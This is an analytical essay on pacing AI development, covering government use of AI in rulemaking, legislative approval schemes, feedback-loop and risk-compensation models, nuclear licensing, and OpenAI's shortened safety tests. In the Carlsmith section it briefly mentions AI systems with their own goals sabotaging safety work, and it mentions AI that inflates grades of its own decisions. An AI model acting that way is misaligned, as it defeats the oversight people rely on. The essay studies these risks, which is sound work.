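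The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, and courts have split on the designations. In August a judge in California found one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing certain national security functions (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

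Military contracts differ from rulemaking, but Katsas's concern applies to any agency that cannot inspect the model it uses. The government's power over suppliers is also a problem for legitimacy, because if a company can lose its federal business after a public disagreement, other suppliers may keep quiet about misuse of their models. The dispute could also reduce the speed that AI was supposed to provide. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so any office that had built its drafting or analysis around Claude would have had to start again with another model.

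The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, tried to settle the question of control in its standard contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts warned that this would override suppliers' safety policies. GSA backed away from the licence in a revised draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

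A broad licence can keep a supplier from limiting how an agency uses its model, but the model's advice about that supplier may still be biased. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by naming the model in the published rule and having both a person and a competitor's model check the passages that affect the supplier. This would not help much where all the leading suppliers want the same thing, such as a longer deadline for compliance.

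### Approval by the legislature

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government AI systems one at a time. Congress would first list protected uses, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI in them by default. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to approve the system. Testing and some narrow systems would need no special approval.

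Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and they have reason to, because they may be prosecuted for obeying them. An AI system might be built to obey without question, and a single system could replace thousands of these people. On this argument, if one AI system does most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as the choice of secretary, whom the Senate already has to confirm.

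One objection is that a gridlocked Congress would approve nothing and keep the government from using AI where it is valuable. LawAI considers this a reasonable worry but thinks that automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse. It suggests a new congressional office of technical experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. The scheme is also safer than a sunset clause if Congress deadlocks, because the ban would stay in force.

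Approval of this kind takes time at the start but need not slow each later decision. Congress would have to allow some updates in advance to avoid voting on every new version of a model. The suggested list would probably not cover software that drafts safety rules or sorts comments, so agencies could keep using most of their current time-saving tools without a vote.

### Who decides the pace

Pacing itself raises the same question of authority. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere about the dangers, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such backing. Karpf expects that if they earn a fifth of what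 the employees at the next desk earn, they will apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before the energy company collapsed.

Amodei's November proposal for federal legislation addresses part of this criticism, because a statute could make access compulsory and punish companies that refuse it. It would not settle who pays the evaluators or how much influence the industry should have over the text. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. If she is right, institutions could in some cases respond faster by using powers they already have than by waiting for a new law or a better drafting tool.

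A company can delay its own model, as Anthropic has, without a public mandate, but it needs one to bind its competitors to the same limit. Even a well-chosen limit would have weak input legitimacy if the companies wrote it and the public had no real chance to change it.

On 25 November 2026, the argument widened from who should control AI to whether AI should make decisions for people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a dispute among AI leaders over whether humans should willingly step aside. Some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported human control.

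Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

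Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often clearly desirable to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, according to the Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). This distinction between governing and carrying out tasks is much less clear for regulation than for cars, because a model that writes a whole rule also makes many of the choices about what the rule requires, and those choices are part of governing. The officials who sign the rule still govern if they can explain the choices, reject them, and answer to elected politicians for the result. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes to review each draft, which would leave officials time to do little more than sign it.

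## The circularity argument

The circularity worry about the benchmark rule can take the form of an argument with six steps.

1. AI may advance as fast as institutions can adapt.
2. AI tools raise institutions' measured adaptation speed.
3. The permitted pace of AI therefore rises.
4. Faster AI produces better tools, which raise the measured speed again.
5. The measure leaves out judgment and legitimacy.
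6. The permitted pace can therefore keep rising with no gain in what the limit should protect.

### Testing the premises

Few supporters of pacing hold the strict benchmark rule. Leicht mentions security and resilience as well as institutions, and Amodei would tie model releases to gains in safety. A government can also set several limits at once. If regulators became faster but safety research did not, a limit based on safety research would still hold AI back. The permitted pace rises automatically only if adaptation speed is the sole limit. Even a looser version of the rule could influence politics, because a company could argue that agencies now work twice as fast and the old restrictions are out of date.

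In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith notes that it may be harder to say when a society is "ready" for AI than when technical research has succeeded. When a goal is that vague, governments are tempted to replace it with something they can count, such as the number of months each rule takes.

The evidence that AI makes institutions faster is mixed. Tools that sort public comments save time, but most figures for drafting speed are targets or forecasts. The circularity argument depends only on a rise in measured speed, which is easier to achieve than a rise in actual speed. An agency that counts drafts or repeal decisions, as DOGE did, can report a huge improvement before any rule has changed. Companies waiting for permission would favour such a measure, and so might agencies that want credit for modernising.

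Better AI leads to better tools. Recent models, for example, invent far fewer citations than those of 2023. But agencies are slow to buy new systems and train staff to use them, so a year of faster AI progress probably does little to speed up the government the following year.

A good measure of adaptation speed would partly reflect judgment, because it includes the time an institution spends repairing failed responses, so an agency whose hasty rules kept losing in court would look slow. Lost legitimacy would also show up if people sued or refused to comply. But these delays appear late. If a rule written in 2027 fails in 2030, AI will have advanced too fast for three years. Other mistakes never enter the measure, because nobody notices them or the damage is beyond repair.

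The conclusion is only that the pace can rise without any improvement in judgment or legitimacy. AI made law students faster and more accurate at checking debt cases, so speed and judgment sometimes improve together. The argument therefore gives no reason to keep AI out of government, but it shows that extra speed alone is a bad reason to let AI advance faster.

### A model of the loop

A simple invented model shows when the loop would run out of control. None of its numbers come from data.

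next year's pace = s + k × this year's pace

Here s is the pace of AI that institutions could match without AI tools, and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is 0.5, each unit of this year's pace adds half a unit to what institutions can match next year. The table sets s to 1 and starts from a pace of 1.

| k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
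| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 4.69 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 9.93 | Grows without limit |

When k is below 1, each year's increase is smaller than the last, and the pace settles at s/(1 − k), or 1/(1 − k) in the table, where s is 1. This final pace is very sensitive to k when k is close to 1, and nobody has measured k. But the worry applies even without runaway growth, because the permitted pace doubles with k at only 0.5, and the formula includes neither judgment nor legitimacy.

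The model may understate the feedback, because the quality of tools probably depends on AI's total capability rather than on how fast it advanced this year. If every unit of accumulated progress added 0.1 to the permitted pace, the pace would grow by 10 per cent a year and double about every seven years. Work that AI cannot speed up would eventually stop this growth. In the earlier example, AI could speed up 30 months of a 48-month rulemaking. Even if it did that work instantly, the other 18 months would remain, so the process would be only 2.67 times as fast.

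A government could break the loop by capping the pace at the slowest of three limits:

permitted pace = the lowest of the limits for speed, judgment and legitimacy

Comparing the three limits would require expressing each as a pace of AI progress. The speed limit is the fastest pace at which decisions still arrive in time. The judgment limit is the fastest pace at which serious errors stay below an agreed number a year, and the legitimacy limit is the fastest pace at which the people affected can still take a real part in the decisions. Suppose k is 0.9, the judgment limit is 1.2 and the legitimacy limit is 1.5. The pace then stops rising at 1.2, and the speed limit stops rising at 2.08 because AI is no longer advancing fast enough to push it higher.

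The judgment limit depends on how often officials make mistakes. Suppose a pace of 1 requires 100 regulatory decisions a year and 2 per cent of them contain a serious error, which makes two serious errors a year. At a pace of 2, officials make 200 decisions, and the same error rate produces four. If the government tolerates only two a year, the pace can't rise to 2 until the error rate falls to 1 per cent.

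If AI really improved all three, the cap would rise, as it should. But judgment and legitimacy are hard to measure. If an agency let an AI system grade its decisions, for example, inflated grades could start the loop again.

### Differential acceleration

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes a way to use AI against its own dangers without making faster AI the reward. It recommends differential acceleration against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and favours three kinds of tool:

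- tools that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems;
- tools that help them cooperate, such as automated negotiators and systems for verifying treaties;
- tools against particular dangers, such as automated safety research and screening for pandemic viruses.

Small changes in timing can matter because they may reverse the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose models become able to help design a dangerous virus in March, and a system to screen orders for its genetic material is due in June. If developers sped up the screening system by four months, it would be ready in February, even if AI in general advanced no faster. They could do this without an international agreement, by collecting specialised training data, building better tests, giving the tool more computing power, or persuading laboratories to adopt it early.

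The obvious objection is that work on useful applications will speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers that this depends on the application. A negotiation tool is peripheral to AI research. Building one might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but the net effect is probably very small. Automating research in one field is different, because the methods may help automate research in others. In that case, the benefit of having the tool sooner has to be weighed against the loss of safety from having less time.

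Software that sorts public comments is peripheral by this test, since it contributes almost nothing to AI research. In the circularity argument, it speeds up AI mainly because the benchmark rule allows AI to move faster when government does. Forethought counts any general acceleration as a drawback. A government that took the same view could adopt the software and keep its limits on AI unchanged.

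Differential acceleration has limits. Companies already have good reasons to build the most profitable tools, so extra funding might speed those up by only weeks or months, though it could speed up neglected tools by years. New models may also make the work obsolete. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them. A negotiation system that quickly produced a binding treaty could therefore make government faster but less legitimate.

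The appendices recommend speeding up good applications over slowing bad ones, partly because almost everyone can support the former. Slowing AI creates opponents, and if one developer holds back, another may take its place. This advice is sensible for a charity or a start-up with no power over its rivals, but less relevant to a legislature, which can bind every developer in its country. Forethought agrees that slowing risky developments should be part of the effort.

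### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also wants to use AI to manage the dangers of AI. He describes two feedback loops in an essay on "AI for AI safety". In the capabilities loop, AI helps to build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can already control to get better at making AI safe, judging its risks and restraining its development. These improvements let them use more capable AI safely, which helps them improve further. Unless the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capabilities loop, people will build AI that they cannot control.

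The safety loop resembles the one in the circularity argument, since AI again helps to justify more AI. But Carlsmith's reason for going ahead is that people can handle the next level of capability safely, which includes judging risk well. A regulator that had only learned to write rules faster would not meet that standard.

If governments stop AI from becoming more capable, safety researchers have to make do with the AI they have, and the safety loop stalls. Carlsmith therefore considers the timing of restraint. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot yet disempower humanity. Time gained there may be worth more than time gained earlier, when AI could help less. But the sweet spot may be very short or not exist. He also says that people who race towards disaster while promising to brake at the last moment deserve scepticism, and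 that early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments practice.

Carlsmith takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether AI has done safety work well, AI systems with their own goals may sabotage that work, and any AI capable enough to help may already be too dangerous to use. He also raises practical worries, such as AI becoming able to automate capabilities research before safety research. In a footnote, he adds that "AI for AI safety" could serve as cover for dangerous development and make people complacent, which is close to the circularity worry.

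Readers raised further objections in the comments:

- One argued that the essay classifies what people say about AI safety better than it describes the real problems. The same reader asked whose safety the model measures, because companies differ in what they can handle and everyone's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith conceded that the series might rely too much on the existing debate, but defended a simple model and said that an earlier essay had covered several of the complications.
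- Another doubted that people could recognise a subtly wrong theory of how an AI system's mind works if AI had produced the theory.
- A third wrote that a circular system "can easily mask problems", and that safety requires outcomes people can prove.

The last two objections also apply to government. A regulator that relies on AI to assess new models may not notice if those assessments get worse. Carlsmith's general answer is that refusing AI's help would be worse, because AI will greatly speed up capabilities research, and safety work done only by people would fall behind unless restraint were strong and lasting. This is a good reason to use AI for safety research, but a weaker reason to trust AI's assessment of whether the research has succeeded.

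AI may also help institutions less than it helps researchers. Carlsmith calls restraint an especially political problem because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and governments. He thinks it is probably harder to solve with large amounts of AI labour. If so, the safety loop is weakest in the institutions that would have to restrain AI.

### Nuclear licensing for AI data centres

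Nuclear power may be a real example of such a loop, because faster licensing could provide more electricity for AI, and better AI could then speed up licensing again. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) reports that technology companies that want nuclear power for AI data centres are also using AI to speed up reactor licensing. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a plan for AI to compile the safety reports that applicants submit, "for human refinement" (Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting* (2025)). The same month, the US Department of Energy chose the laboratory as one of four sites for new AI data centres, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*.

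The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports that a tool called Gordian wrote a 208-page document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. But this was a single chapter of an application, based on preliminary documents for a generic reactor. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert found it comparable to a first version, or "Revision 0", and the tool sometimes confused a reactor's safety limits with its operating ranges. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) estimates that AI could cut the time needed for the regulator's own work by 65 per cent and the labour by up to 77 per cent, if industry and government have the political will.

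The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already become faster, mostly for other reasons. NRC's *Licensing efficiencies* lists construction permits that it reviewed ahead of schedule:

| Project | Planned review | Actual review |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 months | 18 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 months | 10 months |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 months | 18 months |

The commission issued the two Hermes permits in 2023 and 2024. It launched its first generative AI tool, a chatbot for staff, in August 2025, and most of its AI projects were still pilots the following March, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). By June an NRC official was saying that AI had shortened reviews by months (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026). But when staff finished a Texas review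 a month early that October, a spokesperson credited a core team of experts and close work with the applicant (Simon August, *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over*, 2026).

The Texas project also shows how slow this loop is. In November the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors designed by X-energy, which has an agreement with Amazon, but these reactors are planned for a Dow chemical site. Dow has not committed to building them, and they would need a separate licence to operate. Young (2026) notes in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs also remain high. Nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years, so saving nine months on a review, as at Kemmerer, would shorten a ten-year project by only 7.5 per cent, which means k is small in the model.

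The case is better evidence that a measure of speed can leave out judgment. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, that the purpose of licensing is for the people responsible for a reactor to understand and control its risks, and that the documents are only a means to that end. Engineers gain some of that understanding by comparing designs and working out what could go wrong. If AI writes a convincing safety report, they may submit it sooner but understand the reactor less well. Guerra and Khlaaf also expect automation bias to make subtle errors hard to catch, and think that proper checking could take longer than writing the report by hand. Some of their evidence is out of date, including tests of GPT-4o's factual accuracy and a study in which early-2025 tools slowed programmers down, but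 their point about understanding would hold even if the AI made no mistakes.

Supporters of faster licensing reply that much of the delay adds nothing to safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits the NRC with shortening reviews without making them less diligent or changing their substance. This is plausible where staff had been repeating work or waiting for documents. But a critic quoted in Udinmwen's *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (2026) complained of "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date". If the critic is right, the NRC has postponed some of the work until the operating licence, and comparing the length of construction reviews overstates the time saved.

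Political pressure could speed up licensing even if AI saved no time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors, including designs with no safety record, and to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the White House had already weakened the NRC's independence and that demand for AI was being used to justify a higher risk to the public. An AI regulator could face the same pressure from the companies that want its approval.

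### Pacing rules that avoid the loop

A pacing rule avoids the circularity argument if faster paperwork does not automatically raise the permitted pace.

| Rule | Effect of faster institutions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rule | AI may advance faster | Ignores judgment and legitimacy |
| Lowest of three limits | AI may advance faster only if judgment and legitimacy allow it | Two of the limits are hard to measure |
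| Fast stop, slow release | Dangerous models stop sooner, but new ones come out no earlier | False alarms and political abuse |
| Fixed minimum review | Reviewers examine more in the same time | The period may not suit the model |
| Weighing risk against delay | AI may advance sooner only if the risk has fallen | Nobody can estimate the risk precisely |

Under a rule that makes stopping fast and release slow, a regulator might use AI to monitor models already in use and suspend a dangerous one within a day. Releasing a new model, or restoring a suspended one, would still take at least 90 days and require officials to give their reasons. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the regulator could react to danger sooner, but companies could not release models any earlier. The difference is reasonable because a mistaken suspension usually causes financial loss and inconvenience, while a mistaken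 release could do irreversible harm. But suspending a model that hospitals depend on could also hurt people, and a government might use the power to punish a company it disliked, so a court should review each suspension quickly.

Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and letting it continue "green-lighting", and thinks a workable system needs both. Within one country, a neutral body could approve each new level of capability if the company's safety case, a detailed argument that the next system will be safe, meets the standards. This is much harder between rival countries, because the inspectors might pass one country's technical secrets to another.

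Slow approval also gives competitors time to catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. A pause might slow these efficiency gains, and AI might speed them up, but either way a rule that slows releases needs a way to restrain the projects it does not cover.

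Fixed minimum review periods, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, are simpler. If AI tools double reviewers' speed, the reviewers can run twice as many tests in that time, and the company still has to wait. The NRC's deadlines instead set a maximum, which makes reviewers decide even if they still have questions. A legislature can combine the two by setting a minimum of three months and a maximum of nine, with the application failing if the regulator has not approved it by then. This prevents approval by default, but a regulator could block a model by doing nothing, so companies would need a right to appeal.

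A minimum period does not guarantee a careful review. If 20 companies submit models in the same week, the regulator may spend most of the 90 days on other applications. The law could also require a minimum number of reviewer hours for each model. It would need a way to lengthen the period for unusually dangerous models, as Amodei proposes, since 90 days may be far too short for a kind of system nobody has tested before.

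Carlsmith's discussion of the harms of delay suggests another rule, which is to wait as long as waiting reduces the risk enough to justify the harm. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. He reckons that even if it eliminated them, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which harm one counts. A fall from 10 to 8 per cent would easily justify the year, but a fall from 2 to 1.95 per cent would not, by either standard.

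Under this rule, faster institutions would change the pace only if they reduced the risk. But nobody can measure the risk from AI to a tenth of a percentage point. If a regulator relied on AI to estimate it, an overconfident estimate could lead the regulator to go ahead too soon, and officials would have no independent figure to check it against. Fixed waiting periods are cruder, but a company or an agency can't shorten them by producing a more optimistic forecast.

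## Risk compensation in AI oversight

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity seem safer. Companies and officials may do this even without a benchmark rule that encourages it. For example, a regulator that can suspend a dangerous AI model within days may become more willing to approve models it has doubts about.

### Partial, full and more-than-full offset

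Suppose a regulator mistakenly approves two dangerous models a year, and each stays in use for 30 days before officials suspend it. The public then faces 60 days of exposure a year. New monitoring software shortens the 30 days to 10, which should cut the total to 20. But if officials also start approving models more freely, they lose some or all of the gain.

| Dangerous models approved a year | Days of exposure | Share of the expected gain lost | Offset |
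|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0% | None |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | Partial |
| 6 | 60 | 100% | Full |
| 9 | 90 | 175% | More than full |

The example assumes that harm builds up day by day. If a model can do irreversible damage on its first day, faster suspension doesn't help, and looser approvals add to the danger.

Doing more of something that has become safer can be reasonable. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Few people would prefer that world. Similarly, even 90 days of exposure might be acceptable if the looser approvals also brought many useful models into use.

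The decision is harder to defend if officials are wrong about the risk or if other people bear it. Suppose they believe the software catches dangerous models in 10 days when it takes 25. They approve four such models, expecting a total of 40 days of exposure, but the public is exposed for 100 days.

### A model of one lab's choice

Trammell's post sets out a simple model of when the offset is large. It has only one lab, so competition plays no part. People outside the lab first do an amount of safety work, S. The lab sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

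P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises.

The lab's utility is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k if everyone survives. One unit of C is whatever increase in capability adds one unit to the lab's utility. The constant k is how much better the lab considers life without the risky AI than the catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises

expected utility = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

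A small increase in C raises the lab's utility at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops increasing C when the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, or chooses C = 0 if S is less than k. Substituting this value of C into the first formula gives P = e^(−(1 − k/S)) whenever C is above zero. The table shows the chance of survival for three values of k.

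| Safety work (S) | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| 10 | 41% | 37% | 33% |

If k is 0, the lab raises C enough to cancel the whole benefit of any extra safety work. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 would raise that chance from 61 to 78 per cent if the lab kept C at 1. Instead the lab raises C to 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. This is still a sensible choice by the lab's own standards, because its expected utility rises from about 1.2 to 1.9, but people who care more about survival and less about C are worse off. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, which means the lab considers life without the AI worse than the catastrophe.

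These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Under the survival formula, a lab with twice as much safety work can double C at the same risk, so safety work in effect reduces the risk of adding capability. Research that made moderately capable systems much safer, but did little for the most powerful ones, would give the lab less reason to increase capability.

The model also puts no upper limit on C. If k is 1 and C cannot go above 3, the chance of survival still falls to 47 per cent as S rises to 4, but then recovers to 74 per cent when S is 10 and 90 per cent when S is 30. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Once planes were safe enough for many people to use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers would gain little from more reckless flying.

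If the lab had to commit to a value of C before outsiders did their safety work, the work could only help. In practice developers respond after a delay, so the risk is lower until they do. A lab does more harm if it overestimates how much the safety work achieves. If it believes S is twice its true value, it sets C at 2S − k, and with k at 0 the chance of survival drops from 37 to 14 per cent.

One reader objected that labs can speed up in response to safer systems only if safety concerns are holding them back, and that this wasn't happening. Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024 and took no position on how large the effect would be for AI, but expected it to grow once AI offered greater rewards at greater risk. At least one lab is now clearly holding back. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, so better filters would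 lead directly to more releases. The pause is meant to work this way, which is sensible if the filters reduce the risk enough.

### Races between developers

Competition gives developers a stronger reason to trade a safety gain for more capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies can accept more risk to get a more capable system. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* illustrates the model with a hypothetical breakthrough that lets everyone align many AI systems cheaply. In this example, the systems deployed a few years later are as risky as before, because companies have used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems in an effort to outdo their rivals.

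Companies cannot respond to a safety improvement by raising performance if they are already close to the highest performance they can achieve. The model therefore implies, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Careful companies have held back some performance, so a small safety improvement may tempt them to go further. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that the added risk would exceed the safety gain, because in this model that requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins.

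*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that risk compensation between rival states can weaken or reverse the benefit of making a technology safer when the states are not yet deploying its riskiest versions. In the paper's model, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. One example has two moderately hostile states, with one ahead of the other. Both can avoid the most powerful version if each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they have. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although reducing it much further would make one less likely.

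In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep developing AI until the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. Suppose each step forward raises a company's profits by 10 per cent, and the hazard at each point is 1 per cent times the number of steps taken so far. The companies stop after 10 steps, by which time the chance of a disaster is 39 per cent. If safety research halves the hazard at every point, they go on for 20 steps and the chance rises to 63 per cent. This happens even though both companies are rational and each can see what the other is doing.

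A later model is more favourable to faster institutions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add a safety threshold, which can stand for alignment research or for how well prepared institutions are. A disaster is possible only while the leading company is beyond the threshold. The threshold advances at a speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which companies can develop AI. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant λ, companies that start level at the threshold

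- cannot sustain pacing if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β);
- may either race or pace if λ is between that value and (1 − g)α;
- can pace, while permanent all-out racing is no longer stable, if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 1.2, the companies can pace, meaning they keep level with the threshold and run no risk. If someone reduces the hazard to 0.4, pacing breaks down. But if g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4 is high enough to sustain pacing.

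The model separates two kinds of safety gain. Making it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold encourages racing, while moving the threshold forward faster encourages restraint, because a company then gains less by running ahead of it. Institutions that actually prepare faster could therefore make companies more willing to pace themselves, and AI could advance faster without added risk. However, the model assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. If an agency only writes rules faster, companies may act as if the threshold had moved when it hasn't.

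### Evidence from cars, racing and banks

Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety is the classic source for risk compensation, sometimes called the Peltzman effect. According to Trammell, Peltzman found that drivers largely offset safety improvements by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no offset, but the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series.

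The difference between ordinary driving and racing fits the model. Most drivers gain little from driving recklessly, even in a very safe car, but a racing driver may win by going slightly faster and so has reason to trade extra protection for speed. Frontier AI companies are more like racing drivers in this respect, though this is only an analogy.

Studies that find no offset may have stopped too soon, since drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. Even so, Trammell observes that most safety measures seem to do some good when researchers measure their effects. Partial offset is therefore a better starting assumption for AI than full offset, though the race models are a reason to worry about a larger offset.

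Research on bank supervision found that better oversight made banks more cautious. Brazil's central bank uses a data system that warns supervisors of possible problems, often before a bank has broken any rule. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) compared how banks changed after supervisors contacted them following a warning with how uncontacted banks changed over the same period. The contacted banks reported about 20 per cent more bad loans and set aside about 20 per cent more money for losses, which suggests that they had been understating their risks. They also became stricter with firms that were behind on payments. Relative to other borrowers, these firms received 5 per cent less credit, paid interest rates 10 per cent higher, and had to repay their loans about 15 per cent sooner.

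According to Degryse and colleagues, this happened because hearing from the central bank taught banks how much officials can see and what worries them. The effect was stronger when more experienced supervisors handled the case and when the bank's headquarters was further away. Other banks in the same municipality also changed their risk reporting, even though supervisors had not contacted them. The caution slightly hurt the weaker borrowers, whose employment and revenue fell by about 1 per cent.

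The Brazilian system made banks expect closer scrutiny without making risky loans any safer for them, so it had the opposite effect to a safer car. An AI regulator might get a similar result from software that detects when a company has understated a model's dangers. But the study doesn't show how supervisors respond to their own greater confidence. A central bank that trusts its warning system might later relax its rules and let all banks take more risk, and comparing contacted banks with others would not reveal that.

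### Shorter safety testing at OpenAI

The best-known possible case of risk compensation in AI oversight is at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight staff and outside testers said they now had "just days" for work that used to take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4. One current tester thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

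The Decoder reports that OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. Critics also questioned which models the company tested. Some of its more expensive tests involve retraining a model on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become, and OpenAI had reportedly run these only on older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

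Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report for its article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A shorter list of risks could also shorten testing, but the reported cuts to testing time came before the update.

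At least three explanations fit these facts. Automation may have let OpenAI do the same tests in less time, in which case it took no extra risk. Competition may have forced the company to release models sooner, and it may have used automation to justify this afterwards. TechBriefly attributes the cuts to competition, particularly from companies such as DeepSeek that publish their models' weights. The third possibility, and the only one that is risk compensation, is that managers trusted the automated tests so much that they accepted a schedule they would otherwise have refused.

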